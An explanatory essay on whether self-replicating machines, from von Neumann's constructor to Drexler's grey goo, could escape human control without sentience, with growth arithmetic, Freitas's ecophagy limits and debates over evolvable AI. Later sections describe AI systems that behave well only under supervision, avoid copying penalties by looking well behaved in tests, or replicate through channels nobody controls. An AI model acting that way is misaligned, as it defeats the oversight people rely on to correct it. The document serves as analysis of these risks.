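# Could Self-Replicating Machines Get Out of Control Without Being Sentient?

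## What is a self-replicating machine, and what would losing control of one mean?

A self-replicating machine makes working copies of itself. A *replicator* is any machine, program or organism that does this. Most of the replicators people have had to deal with so far have been living things, such as bacteria, weeds and rabbits. Programs that copy themselves arrived with the computer. Most physical self-replicating machines are still only designs on paper. The early working ones, which Lionel Penrose and Homer Jacobson built in the 1950s, joined simple units that a person had already made.

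A self-replicating machine differs from other dangerous equipment because its copies also make copies. A carmaker has a list of the cars that might share a fault, but one faulty replicator may become two by the evening and a thousand by the end of the week, with nobody keeping track of them. People worry that such machines might spread like a virus or a weed, with nobody steering them and no wish of their own to spread. Judging that risk requires some idea of how a machine could copy itself and a rule for how fast the number of copies grows.

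### Von Neumann's scheme

The theory of self-replicating machines goes back to John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who lectured on the problem at the University of Illinois in December 1949. Arthur Burks edited the lectures and a later manuscript into *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, published in 1966, after von Neumann's death. Von Neumann was puzzled that organisms reproduce without getting simpler, and have even grown more elaborate over the course of evolution. It seemed that each generation of machines should be simpler than the last, because a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, and a machine that builds another must hold a full plan of it as well as rules for building it.

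To get past this, von Neumann imagined a machine afloat among an unlimited supply of simple parts, of about a dozen kinds: girders, switches, "muscles" that contract, tools that weld and cut. The machine catches whatever parts bump into it and tests them to find out what they are (a muscle shortens when stimulated, a girder does nothing). It has three units:

- a constructor, A, which takes a coded description of any machine X and builds X from the parts around it, using up the description as it goes;
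- a copier, B, which takes a description and turns out two of the same, without acting on what is in it;
- a control, C, which switches the other two on in the right order.

The description of a machine X, written φ(X), is a long chain of parts that works like a punched tape. When the trio A+B+C is given its own description, φ(A+B+C), the control first starts the copier, which makes a second description. The control then starts the constructor, which uses up one description as it builds a new A+B+C. Finally, the control attaches the remaining description to the new trio and releases the two together. The offspring has everything it needs to do the same again. The parent, as Burks noted, can no longer reproduce because it has given away its last description. If the copier instead brings the total to three descriptions, the parent keeps one and both machines can reproduce.

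This isn't circular, because each unit works for any X, and the trio's own description goes in only afterwards. None of the three can reproduce alone.

Von Neumann's machine copies itself from a description because, he argued, inspecting itself would disturb the parts being copied. It would have to prod each part and watch how it reacts, which would set other parts moving and change the original before the copy was finished. A description stays still while it is read, but it takes up a lot of space. In von Neumann's later version, where the machine is a pattern of cells on a grid, the description fills more than twice as many cells as the machine it describes, so no machine can hold its own description inside itself cell for cell. If the description also had to include a description of itself, it would never end. *From Idea to Reality*, a historical survey of self-reproducing machines, explains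 that the solution is to use one tape twice: the constructor reads it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. The survey compares this to a Lego kit whose manual is also built of Lego, where the kit can read, carry out and copy the manual. Living cells reproduce in the same way, with DNA as the tape.

Two other features of the scheme matter for control. First, the tape can describe an extra machine, D, which every generation builds alongside its own copy, so a replicator can do work besides copying. Second, random errors can change the tape. An error in the description of A, B or C will usually stop the machine from reproducing properly, but an error in the description of D will not, so the offspring and their descendants will carry a slightly different machine, D′. Von Neumann thought most random changes would be lethal, but the rest are inherited without anyone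 having designed them.

Von Neumann left fuel and energy out of his design, which also has no means of repair. He assumed that finished parts would be floating within reach.

### Replicators that need help and replicators that don't

That last assumption matters a good deal. Von Neumann's machine lives in a well-stocked pond, and outside the pond it makes nothing.

A blacksmith can use a hammer, tongs and an anvil to forge another hammer and another pair of tongs, and eventually a whole second set of tools. In that sense the tools can reproduce, but only when a smith uses them. A manufacturing system that people can use to make a duplicate of it, but that depends on outside instructions, materials or labour, is an *autoproductive system*. A machine shop is a larger example. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of the field, describes how a NASA consultant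 named Bradley concluded that a shop could replicate itself completely if skilled people ran it and kept it supplied with raw materials. The nanofactory, a proposed desktop-size factory full of molecular machines under outside control, would also be an autoproductive system.

A *free-range replicator*, at the other end, copies itself in an unprepared environment from what it finds there, as a dandelion does. Engineers place the many cases in between by their *closure*, the share of its own parts, materials, energy and information that a replicating system can supply for itself. Even organisms don't make everything they need. A rabbit, for example, has to get vitamins from its food. A robot that could build all of itself except the computer chips would have high closure, but it would still stop copying itself when the chips ran out.

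Whether a replicator counts as free-range also depends on where it is. A bacterium that thrives in soil may die on a dry table. A *worm*, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without a user's help, can't replicate without computers, but a network of badly protected ones provides everything it needs. In von Neumann's terms, a worm is little more than the tape, because the computers it reaches already contain the machinery that reads and copies it.

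The three kinds of machine at issue are computer worms, full-size robots and molecular machines. To copy themselves, full-size robots need mines, foundries and assembly lines, or some compact substitute for them. In *Engines Of Creation* (1986), the book that brought molecular machines to a wide public, K. Eric Drexler calls these robots "clanking replicators" and points out that they are at a disadvantage because they must manufacture their parts before they can assemble them. A molecular machine can skip that step because its parts are atoms, which already exist.

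### Drexler's assembler and the grey goo

The book centres on the *assembler*, a proposed molecular machine that builds structures by placing molecules one at a time. Drexler pictures a box with a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long. A tape behind the box drives the arm's movements and tool changes. Conveyors bring molecules to the arm, which presses them into place so that they bond. An assembler like this might contain a million atoms.

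To copy itself, an assembler would also need a tape reader, chemical processors, more arms and probably a small computer. Drexler estimates that all of this would take under 150 million atoms, then rounds up to a billion to be safe. Drexler also assumes a speed of a million atoms per second, because a fast enzyme already handles almost a million molecules per second. At that rate, assembling a billion atoms takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. This is the *replication time*, the time one replicator needs to make one copy, and it is close to that of a bacterium in good conditions.

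Drexler then imagines one such replicator in a bottle of chemicals. If only the original built copies, one every 1,000 seconds, it would make 36 in ten hours, and a century of work would produce a visible speck. But the copies also build copies, so the number of machines doubles every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be 2³⁶ machines, about 68.7 billion. With enough chemicals, they would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but Drexler notes that the bottle would run out of chemicals long before then.

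The arithmetic is right. At a billion carbon atoms each, the 68 billion machines present at ten hours would together weigh between one and two milligrams, about as much as a coarse grain of sand. They would reach a ton about eight hours later, so there would be almost nothing to see for more than half of the first day.

The replicators in the bottle threaten no one because they depend on the chemicals supplied to them, which are finite. Seven chapters later, Drexler considers assembler-based replicators that could feed on ordinary matter outdoors. Artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than solar cells might crowd out real plants, and tough, omnivorous "bacteria" might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This is the *grey goo* scenario, in which molecular replicators loose in the environment consume living matter on a large scale. The machines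 need not be grey or gooey. Drexler used the name to make the point that something able to outcompete all life could still be less interesting than a single species of crabgrass. Robert Freitas, who later tried to quantify the limits of such an outbreak in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, preferred the word *ecophagy*, the eating of an ecosystem.

Retellings often conflate the bottle example with the grey goo scenario. The bottle example shows only that doubling is fast. Whether anything could keep doubling outside a bottle depends on chemistry and engineering.

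### How fast a population grows, and why it stops

Drexler's machines never break and nobody removes them. Real ones would suffer both, and Freitas and Merkle borrow the standard rule for this from population biology:

N(t) = N₀ · e^((b − d)t)

Here N₀ is the number of replicators at the start, N(t) is the number after a time t, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The rate of copying, b, is the number of copies each replicator makes per unit of time. The rate of loss and removal, d, is the number of replicators that break down or get destroyed per unit of time, divided by the number present. If b is larger than d, the population grows exponentially. If d is larger, it shrinks, and if the two are equal, it stays the same size.

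Epidemiologists usually state the same condition in another form. A replicator that faces a loss rate d survives for an average time of 1/d and makes copies at the rate b during that time, so it leaves an average of b/d copies before it stops or someone removes it. This average is the *reproduction number*, and it is above one exactly when b is larger than d. It does not measure how fast the population grows. With a reproduction number of two, the population may double every hour or every decade, depending on how quickly the machines make copies and are lost.

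To match Drexler's doubling every 1,000 seconds, b must be about 0.69 copies per 1,000 seconds, or 2.5 an hour. It is less than one per 1,000 seconds because new copies in the formula appear and start work continuously, while Drexler's all finish together at the end of a round. The table is for 1,000 such machines, and only the losses vary.

| Loss rate d, compared with b | Reproduction number | What the population does | Number after ten hours |
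|---|---|---|---|
| no losses | unlimited | doubles every 1,000 seconds | about 69 trillion |
| half of b | 2 | doubles every 2,000 seconds | about 262 million |
| nine-tenths of b | 1.1 | doubles every 2.8 hours | about 12,000 |
| equal to b | 1 | holds steady | 1,000 |
| one-tenth above b | 0.9 | halves every 2.8 hours | about 80 |

Destroying one machine for every two built cuts the total after ten hours by a factor of more than 250,000, but the number of machines keeps growing, so the effort eventually fails.

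The rule assumes that all the replicators are alike, that they copy continuously and that resources never run short. No population meets the last condition for long. According to Freitas and Merkle, unbroken exponential growth requires plenty of material, energy and information, somewhere for waste to go, room to move, and little harm from ageing, predators or outside interference. If any of these conditions fails, growth slows or stops.

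Lack of space alone can end exponential growth. Freitas and Merkle quote an analysis of six-sided factories that would spread across the Moon by budding off copies edge to edge. Doubling would end after five generations because neighbours would block the machines in the middle. After that, only machines at the rim could multiply, and the total would rise roughly with the square of time. Starting colonies at many separate points would delay this until the colonies met. Travel speed also limits growth, because a population can't spread faster than its members, or the wind or water that carries them, can move.

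Biologists often describe the slowing with the *logistic* equation, dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), where N is the population, r is the growth rate when resources are plentiful and K is the largest population the environment can support. While N is small, the term in brackets is close to one and growth is exponential. As N nears K, that term approaches zero and growth slows, giving an S-shaped curve. Every outbreak therefore levels off, but K depends on what the replicators can use, not on how many of them people can tolerate. Rabbits and weeds, for example, sometimes overrun a farm before their numbers level off.

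### What counts as losing control

Here, a population of replicators is out of control when its makers can no longer suppress it without unacceptable harm or expense. This test is deliberately looser than "nobody can destroy it", because almost any outbreak can be stopped by measures drastic enough, such as burning a forest or switching off a network that hospitals rely on. A population can therefore be out of control even if each machine is easy to break.

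Under the growth rule, holding a population down means getting b/d below one. Makers can lower b by withholding something the machines need, or raise d by destroying them. The effort required depends heavily on when they begin. To stop 1,000 of Drexler's replicators from increasing, someone would have to remove about 2,500 an hour. With 68 billion, they would have to remove about 170 billion an hour, even though the machines and their reproduction number are the same. Smaller machines are also harder to remove. A crew with a truck can collect runaway robots, but Freitas and Merkle warn in their survey that a molecular machine could be small enough to make cleanup "costly and difficult".

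A population of machines can meet this test whatever the cause. The cause could be a design error, a copying mistake of the kind von Neumann described, or a person who released the machines on purpose and never meant to recall them.

### Sentience, intelligence and goal-seeking

Discussions of runaway machines tend to use words for minds, including sentience, intelligence and goal-seeking, which mean different things. *Sentience* is the capacity to have experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing red. *Intelligence* is skill at reaching goals. Most people would say that a newborn mouse has some sentience but not much intelligence, and that the reverse is true of a chess program. *Goal-seeking* requires less than either. In the minimal sense, a system seeks a goal if it acts to bring about some state and corrects for deviations from it, as a thermostat does.

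People find it handy to speak of purpose even where behaviour is never corrected. RNA molecules replicating in a test tube have no nerves or muscles, and each one's behaviour is fixed for as long as it lasts, yet selection has left them behaving in ways that promote their own copying. Drexler accepts the word "purpose" as shorthand when describing them, but calls them "utterly mindless". Some bacteria go a little further, swimming straight while conditions improve and tumbling off in a random direction when conditions get worse, which is enough to bring them to food. Flatworms can learn which way to turn in a simple maze.

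Drexler's chapter on dangers also treats grey goo and advanced artificial intelligence as separate threats. In his account, what AI systems might do depends on "their natures and their goals", while grey goo need only be tough, small and quick to spread to be dangerous.

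## Does a machine need a mind to escape human control?

The word "mind" can mean sentience or intelligence, and the answer depends on which is meant. A machine does not need sentience to spread out of control. It is harder to say whether it needs intelligence, because that depends on how difficult its surroundings are and how hard people try to get rid of it.

### What a runaway population needs

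A population of replicators can outgrow human control if it has:

- energy in a form the machines can use, such as sunlight, fuel or mains electricity;
- materials that they can find and turn into working parts;
- a plan that they can copy accurately enough for the offspring to work;
- a way to spread, even if it is only the wind, because a population that stays put soon uses up what is around it;
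- tolerance of the heat, cold, damp, dirt and chemicals that they meet;
- copying that outpaces removal, so that the reproduction number stays above one.

A dandelion lives on sunlight, air, water and soil minerals, and every seed carries the genetic instructions for growing another plant. It survives frost and mowing, and its seeds travel on the wind and sprout faster than most gardeners can weed. Yet it has no nervous system, and few biologists think it feels anything. This suggests that a self-replicator doesn't need feelings to become hard to control.

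All six conditions concern what a machine can do and what surrounds it. Two machines that behaved identically in the same surroundings would spread equally fast, even if only one of them had experiences. Bacteria and weeds spread with very little information processing, which weakens the objection that any machine meeting the conditions would have to be sentient because experience comes with certain kinds of processing. Some machines may have to be sentient for that reason, but their processing would still be what let them obtain energy and materials.

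Writers on AI risk have also argued that a machine can be dangerous without being conscious. Tamlyn Hunt, who studies consciousness, pointed out in Scientific American's *Here's Why AI May Be Extremely Dangerous* that a nuclear bomb can kill millions of people without being conscious. A weed is a closer comparison to a self-replicating machine, because it spreads without anyone directing it, while a bomb goes off once, where somebody aimed it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, extends the point to systems that evade oversight. A completely unconscious system could behave well under supervision and badly without it, if it could tell the two situations apart.

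*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) argues that AI would be safer if people could prove that it had no experiences. One of its worries is that an AI might see itself as a "utility monster", a being that gains so much more from resources than anyone else that a utilitarian would give it everything. Such an AI might decide that killing all humans was morally right. But the danger comes from the AI's belief about itself, which an unconscious system could also hold by mistake. The paper accepts that safety problems would remain even if no AI were conscious. The utility monster worry applies only to machines that can reason about ethics, which a runaway replicator needn't be able to do.

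### Five unnoticed days

Suppose one machine gets loose, and it and each of its copies make new copies at an average rate of 0.1 per hour, or one every ten hours. If nobody notices for five days and none of the machines break, the expected number of machines under the growth rule is e^(0.1 × 120), or e¹², which is about 163,000.

Suppose that, from the start, breakdowns, bad weather and a caretaker together remove machines at a rate of 0.08 per machine per hour. The population then grows at only 0.02 per machine per hour, and the expected number after five days is e^2.4, or about 11.

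That 11 is an average over very different outcomes. The first machine may break before it has made any copies, or it and all its descendants may break a little later. The standard formula for random births and deaths gives a 78 per cent chance that no machines are left after five days. If any are left, there are about 51 on average. Many small escapes would therefore end by luck, without anyone understanding or fixing the cause.

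The survivors are still a problem, because the reproduction number is 1.25. On average, the population reaches 163,000 after 25 days instead of five.

Removing the machines is much harder if people start late. If they discover the 163,000 machines on the fifth day and begin removing them at a rate of 0.12 per machine per hour, the population shrinks. But crews have to destroy nearly 20,000 machines in the first hour, and they need another 25 days to get down to the last one. They must also keep finding the same share of those remaining each hour, even as the machines become scarce.

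These figures don't depend on what the machines feel, but intelligence could change them. A machine that was good at finding scrap metal would copy itself faster, and one that hid from the crews would last longer. The serious objection to the idea that mindless machines could get out of control is that, without such skills, they would never copy themselves faster than the crews removed them.

### The argument that grey goo requires AI

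A post on an internet forum makes this objection in detail, listing what a self-replicating machine would need in order to live off the land. It would need energy and a way to move. It would have to identify the elements in the ground, dig them up, and refine them into metals and plastics. Then it would have to make components, assemble them, and give the new machine a copy of the blueprint. Finally, something would have to decide what to do next.

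"Could Self-Replicating Machines Get Out of Control Without Being Sentient?" argues that an instruction as simple as "go straight" would be enough to get a machine moving, but that the machine would run into trouble when it reached ground without the right elements. It couldn't make metal parts out of hydrogen, so it would have to either work out where to look next or redesign itself around what was there. It would also have to compete for resources with other users, including people, who would destroy it once it became a threat. A dumb machine would lose, because anyone could pick it up and scrap it for parts.

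The author concludes that a replicator could threaten humanity only if it had, or evolved, a powerful intelligence. The danger would then come from a decision-making system whose aims had drifted from its designers' intentions. AI alignment researchers are already trying to solve this problem, and the author sees little reason to study grey goo separately.

The argument works best against full-size machines built from many different materials. Each additional element a machine needs is another it can run out of and have to search for. But several people who replied to the post pointed out that a replicator could need only a few elements.

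One commenter imagined a replicator that needs only carbon dioxide and water, which it could get almost anywhere from the air and the sea. It would not need onboard AI. It might be a modified bacterium, or an airborne mould that grew on every surface and used up the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere until the planet froze. The commenter thought something like this had almost happened in the Azolla event about 49 million years ago, when a floating fern spread over the Arctic Ocean and took up a great deal of carbon. The example supports the claim that such a replicator would not need intelligence, but it is weaker evidence that one could act quickly, because the episode lasted for hundreds of thousands of years. Carbon dioxide and water also contain only three elements, while every known organism needs others, including nitrogen, phosphorus and several metals. The commenter's bacterium could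 take nitrogen from the air, but it would need another source of phosphorus.

Other replies gave examples of replicators that already exist. Plagues do serious harm without turning everything into copies of themselves. A computer virus usually has no intelligence either. Its designer may have thought hard about security holes, but the virus just enters the same fixed string of text into every box it finds.

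The virus example suggests more generally that a designer's intelligence can substitute for a machine's. One commenter described a machine the size of an ant that copies itself in an hour from wood, plastic, grass or flesh. It has a poisonous bite, heads for dark corners, and always sends a few offspring elsewhere before the nest gets big enough to notice. It occasionally builds a small drone to scatter more ants far away. Each ant follows a few fixed rules, and only the designer who chose them needed intelligence. The example answers the claim that a machine must be intelligent while it evades control. It doesn't show that anyone could build the ant, and digesting both plastic and grass is a lot to expect of a machine.

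Fixed rules also have a weakness, because once people learn them, the machine can't change its plan. The commenters replied that people might not have time. If replicators kill almost everyone within a few days of being discovered, people will have little chance to engineer a defence. If the defenders have machines that multiply as fast as the attackers but release them ten doublings late, the attackers will outnumber them by about a thousand to one for as long as both sides keep doubling. A fast enough machine doesn't have to outthink anybody, which is why the same commenter thought that any defence would have to exist in advance.

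The post's author conceded that replicators without AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of a major natural disaster or worse. But the author still thought they could not wipe out humanity, because people would defend at least part of the resources they live on, and the machines would have to outsmart people "in some sense" to take all of them. The concession matters because an outbreak can be out of control long before it threatens everyone.

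Neither side's argument relies on sentience. The author requires the machines to be able to choose, redesign and compete, and a machine that did these things would be equally dangerous whether or not it felt anything. The two sides disagree about how much skill spreading takes and whether the machine itself must have that skill.

A machine may not need much computing power to escape human control. In their 2004 survey, Freitas and Merkle estimated that human-equivalent thinking takes between 10 trillion and 1,000 trillion operations per second. A medical nanorobot that repairs cells would need a billion at most, by their estimates, and one that does the work of a red blood cell might need only a thousand. They found a similar gap in memory, and concluded that a replicator is unlikely to contain an AI unless its designers deliberately include one. But their medical robots would work inside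 a warm body that supplies them with fuel, so these estimates are weak evidence of what a machine would need to survive outdoors. Bacteria are better evidence. The genome of the gut bacterium *E. coli* would fit into a little over a megabyte, and its relatives live in soil, rivers and drains all over the world.

There are many levels of intelligence between bacteria and humans. *Robot Evolution*, a paper on the ethics of robots that breed, argues that animal-level intelligence could be enough for physical robots to do significant harm. Even weak and stupid robots might manage complex tasks together, as ants and wasps do.

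### How copying errors could change behaviour

The forum post's second argument is that inherited copying errors of the kind von Neumann described could make an initially harmless machine's descendants dangerous. This partly works against the post's conclusion.

The Polish science fiction writer Stanisław Lem explored this idea in his novel *The Invincible*, first serialised in 1963. A spaceship's crew land on a planet where clouds of tiny metal "flies" attack them. One of the scientists works out that the flies descend from machines that an alien ship left behind millions of years earlier. Those machines competed with one another, and the large, sophisticated ones lost. Lem called this evolution of non-living matter "necroevolution". A single fly can do very little, but a swarm can wipe a person's memory with a magnetic field. The humans eventually leave the planet, even though their weapons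 are far more powerful.

Evolution of this kind requires only that copies sometimes differ, that they pass their differences on, and that some differences lead to more copies than others. The forum post gives a simple example. An engineer programs a machine to move west one kilometre, make one copy, and repeat. A cosmic ray then deletes the "k" from "km" in one machine's program, so its descendants copy themselves after every metre. If walking takes up most of a machine's time, the altered machines will multiply far faster than the others and soon make up nearly the whole population, even though no machine wanted more offspring.

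Unlike the change in this example, most random changes to a program don't leave a sensible instruction behind. How often they do depends on the design. *Mechanical Self-replication* (2024), which sets out plans for a replicator made of simple mechanical parts, predicts that a single flipped bit in the plan would have little effect in most places, because only the position and orientation of the active parts matter much, but that adding or deleting a bit would have profound effects. A design that tolerates small errors is more reliable, but it also lets more of them survive into the next generation, where selection can act on them.

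Attempts to control the machines can also select for machines that are better at avoiding removal. Suppose that crews hold a population of a million machines steady by removing a tenth of them every hour, exactly as fast as the machines copy themselves. A copying error then produces a machine that is 10 per cent less likely to be removed, and its copies inherit the change. Its line grows by an average of 1 per cent an hour, while the number of other machines stays the same. Nine in ten such lines would die out by chance, but one that survived would number about a million, on average, after seven weeks.

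Carl Sagan and William Newman feared something similar on a much larger scale. In 1983 they argued that no wise civilisation would build self-replicating space probes, because a mutation might remove the limit on their numbers. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) describes the outcome they feared as a technological cancer that turns all the matter in the galaxy into probes. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) discusses a proposal that some probes would mutate and begin to prey on the rest, which would slow the spread. It objects that predators no faster than their prey would struggle to catch them.

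### Keeping the copies exact

The physicist Frank Tipler accepted that probes might mutate, but replied that engineers can decide in advance how many copying errors to allow. Evolution, by contrast, has no foresight, so living things copy their genes only as accurately as selection happens to have made them.

One method is a checksum, a number that the machine calculates from the entire plan. After copying the plan, the machine repeats the calculation on the copy and discards the copy if the numbers differ. A random error goes undetected only if the damaged plan happens to give the same number, which occurs about once in 4.3 billion damaged copies with a 32-bit checksum and about once in 10⁷⁷ with a 256-bit checksum. The 2011 paper on probes estimates that exploring the galaxy would take about 100 billion replications. If every one of these damaged the plan, the 32-bit checksum would miss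 about 23 bad copies, and the 256-bit checksum would almost certainly miss none.

The checker itself might fail. As a second defence, one forum commenter suggested encrypting the plan so that a single changed bit scrambles all the instructions. A machine that skipped the check would then build junk instead of a slightly different machine. The commenter thought that by giving up some performance, engineers could make dangerous mutations so rare that none would ever occur.

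Programmers have already made this choice in simulations. In the simulated world JohnnyVon, strands of simple units drift about and assemble copies of themselves. Its makers designed the first version to allow mutation, and saw limited evolution. They designed the second version to discourage errors, because they wanted it for research on manufacturing, where mutation is a nuisance. *Self-Replicating Strands that Self-Assemble into User-Specified Meshes* reports that they still could not remove every source of error, because the units move freely through space instead of sitting on a grid.

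Physical machines can also accumulate manufacturing errors, which checksums can't prevent. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) points out that cutting, weighing, soldering and screwing are never perfectly accurate. A machine with slightly inaccurate tools will build offspring with slightly worse ones, and the faults can build up over generations even if the plan never changes. The machines would usually stop working as a result, which would help with containment. Molecular machines might suffer less from this, since atoms of the same kind are identical.

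Some faulty parts could change how a machine behaves without stopping it from working. In another of the forum post's examples, a badly made compass sends a line of machines north instead of west. If each machine makes its offspring's compass from the plan, the next generation will turn west again. But if each machine sets the new compass to match its own, the whole line will keep going north, even if the plan is perfect. A designer who wants to rule out evolution therefore has to check the parts as well as the program.

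Error detection also has a more basic limit, because it preserves whatever design it starts with, including a bad one. If makers release a replicator with too high a copying rate, or somebody builds one as a weapon, it will overrun its surroundings without any mutation, and exact copying will keep it dangerous.

### Evolution without a breeder

The psychologist Susan Blackmore argues that people should worry about copying rather than intelligence. *Dangerous Memes; or, What the Pandorans let loose* (2010) describes three kinds of replicator on Earth. The oldest are genes. The next are memes, the habits, songs, stories and skills that people copy from one another. The newest are "temes", Blackmore's word for information that machines copy, vary and select without human help. Each new kind uses the products of the one before it as copying machinery. Each also brings a danger point at which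 it may exhaust or kill its hosts.

Blackmore calls all of these replicators selfish, but says they have no plans, desires or intentions. They multiply whenever conditions allow, regardless of the effect on anything else. On this view, intelligence is a by-product of replication. Human brains, for example, grew large because copying other people had become useful.

Many scholars reject the theory of memes. According to Blackmore, prominent researchers on cultural evolution deny that ideas are replicators. *Dreams of memes and replicator machines* (2009), by a former enthusiast for memes, dismisses Blackmore's third replicator as "handwaving". A common complaint is that people reconstruct ideas instead of copying them, but this matters less for machines, which can copy a file exactly. A stronger objection to the theory as a forecast is that machines still depend on people to build and power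 them. Blackmore accepted this in 2010, but expected it to change once computers could repair themselves and power stations could run without staff.

*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* makes replication even more central, arguing that computers can't succeed humans, however powerful they become, unless they learn to replicate without human help and keep getting better at it. The forum post instead argues that replicators are harmless to humanity as a whole until they become intelligent. Both claims are probably too strong. A single very capable machine might do great damage without copying itself, and pathogens can cause devastating plagues even though they can't think.

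*Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios for AI. In the breeder scenario, people decide which systems get copied, much as farmers choose which cows to breed. In the ecosystem scenario, the systems copy themselves in an open environment, and whatever spreads best becomes common. The researchers think this could be dangerous well before AI matches human intelligence. A summary by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, explains why with the example of the rabies virus, which is far simpler than a dog but has evolved to manipulate the dog's behaviour in ways that help it spread. The researchers also warn that any imperfect control over copying selects for ways around it.

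*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a similar idea mathematically. People who catch an AI system acting in its own interest restrict its copying, so it leaves fewer offspring. The type with the highest growth rate still comes to dominate, and a system could avoid the penalty by appearing well behaved in tests or by copying itself through channels that nobody controls. Neither requires the system to have experiences, because selection would preserve any behavior that happened to avoid the penalty.

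The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, agrees that blind evolution produces selfish replicators, but thinks AI is a long way from it because people still choose which systems to keep, and they choose helpful ones. Even if thousands of companies and hobbyists choose differently, Boudry argues, that is still breeding, just as medieval farmers bred many varieties of crop without a central plan. Müller and colleagues had objected that animal breeders never selected for intelligence, and that greater intelligence could make a system harder to control. Boudry answers that people have selected chess computers for intelligence for decades, and they are no harder to control than before. But a chess computer can only move pieces on a board, so it has had few opportunities to escape.

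In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) respond that breeding can go wrong as well. Breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, and tests may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They also point out that AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments. They concede that this ability did not evolve, but think it could allow evolution to begin. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) suggest that regulators should assess both how capable a system is and whether it can evolve.

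The two sides still agree on a good deal. Boudry expects that some AI systems will eventually start copying themselves in the wild, through accident or malice, and that people would probably never eradicate them completely. They disagree about how bad that would be. Boudry expects a long arms race with no permanent winner, like the one against computer viruses, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey. Boudry allows one exception, prehistoric humans, who were able to drive many large animals to extinction because they were so much cleverer.

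## How would an outbreak of molecular machines unfold?

Drexler warned of grey goo in 1986 but did not calculate what might slow it down. Robert Freitas, then a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, was the first to attempt the calculation, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000). He assumed that someone had already built free-range molecular machines that could digest any living thing. Nobody may ever build them, but the assumption let him calculate how long they would take to turn the world's living matter into copies of themselves.

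The machines in the paper are made mostly of carbon in diamond-like structures. They would feed on living things because they need both carbon and fuel. Living things are about 23 per cent carbon by weight, while the rocks of the Earth's crust are about 0.03 per cent carbon and contain very little that a machine could burn.

### Two hours on paper

Freitas's smallest machine has two molecular arms, a simple computer and about 70 million atoms. An arm of the kind Drexler designed could place about a million molecules a second, so Freitas took 100 seconds as the shortest realistic replication time. Faster arms might cut this to one second, but Freitas thought the extra heat and errors would probably rule that out. The marine bacterium *Vibrio natriegens*, which has the shortest generation time known, needs 7 to 10 minutes to reproduce, according to *Necessary Conditions for Earthly Life Floating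 in the Venusian Atmosphere* (2024). Freitas's machine would therefore copy itself at least four times as fast, and it could consume a much wider range of materials.

With nothing in the way, the machines follow the growth rule for a population without losses, with mass in place of numbers:

M(t) = M₀ · e^(t/τ)

Here τ is the replication time and M₀ is the mass of the first machine, 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. Freitas put the mass of all life at about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, or five trillion tonnes, with enough carbon for 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of machines. Growing from M₀ to 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms takes about 76 replication times, which is 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours.

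If every copy has to be complete before it starts work, as in Drexler's bottle, the machines need 109 doublings, which take about three hours. After two hours they would weigh only eight tonnes in total. More than 99.9 per cent of the building would happen in the last 17 minutes.

These figures only describe how fast the machines could build. *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (2025) points out that a replicator's fastest doubling time can depend on how quickly it either makes new molecules or extracts energy from its surroundings. Freitas's machines would also have to travel, find scarce elements and get rid of heat.

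### Reaching the food

A machine this small can't fly much faster than the wind, which Freitas took to be about 10 metres a second. From a single starting point, the machines would need about a month to reach the other side of the world. The time needed to cover the world falls with the square root of the number of starting points. With 100 evenly spaced sites it is about three days, and with a million, some 20 kilometres apart, it is about 40 minutes. A laboratory accident would normally have one starting point, so a million would mean that somebody had spread the machines on purpose.

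Crowding would slow a single colony, as it would slow the self-copying factories on the Moon. In May 2000, members of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in future technology, argued about Freitas's paper for several days. One of them, Michael Lorrey, pointed out that only the machines at the edge of a colony would have material to consume. Those in the middle would have to shut down, consume their neighbours, or travel further with each generation. Freitas had mentioned that growth confined to the edge is slower than exponential, but the two-hour figure doesn't account for this.

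The machines would have plenty of energy at first. Each square metre of land carries an average of about ten kilograms of living matter, which holds roughly ten times the energy that the same area receives from a full day's sunshine. Burning all of this matter would use only about 0.5 per cent of the oxygen in the air. However, diamond stores more energy than the tissue it would be made from, so the machines might have to burn some of their carbon to build with the rest. Freitas noted that the burned carbon, released as carbon dioxide, would still be lost to living things.

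Some other elements would be harder to find. Freitas found that published designs for a motion controller, a pump and a gear, all parts for molecular machines, contain 4 to 8 per cent sulphur by weight, compared with about 0.2 per cent in the human body. A machine with this composition would have to process far more food to get enough sulphur than to get enough carbon, so copying would take 19 to 41 times as long. The higher figure would stretch the two hours to about three and a half days. Nitrogen, phosphorus and fluorine might also run short, though Freitas expected that careful design could get round most such shortages. Living things face similar limits, and plankton in parts of the open ocean grow slowly because there is too little iron.

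A machine that consumed only one material would be simpler. Freitas thought the highest near-term risk might come from machines that used a uniform, energy-rich material such as tyre rubber or the tar in asphalt, because vehicles and roads would also spread them. The world's road asphalt weighed only about 0.6 per cent as much as its living matter, so an outbreak that consumed the roads would not be grey goo, but it would easily count as out of control.

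### The heat limit

Freitas found that waste heat limits the machines more than distance or scarce elements do. Building anything molecule by molecule gives off heat, and if too many machines work at once, the heat damages their raw material or the machines themselves. Drexler had estimated that ordinary methods would release about 100 megajoules per kilogram built, roughly the heat from burning three litres of petrol.

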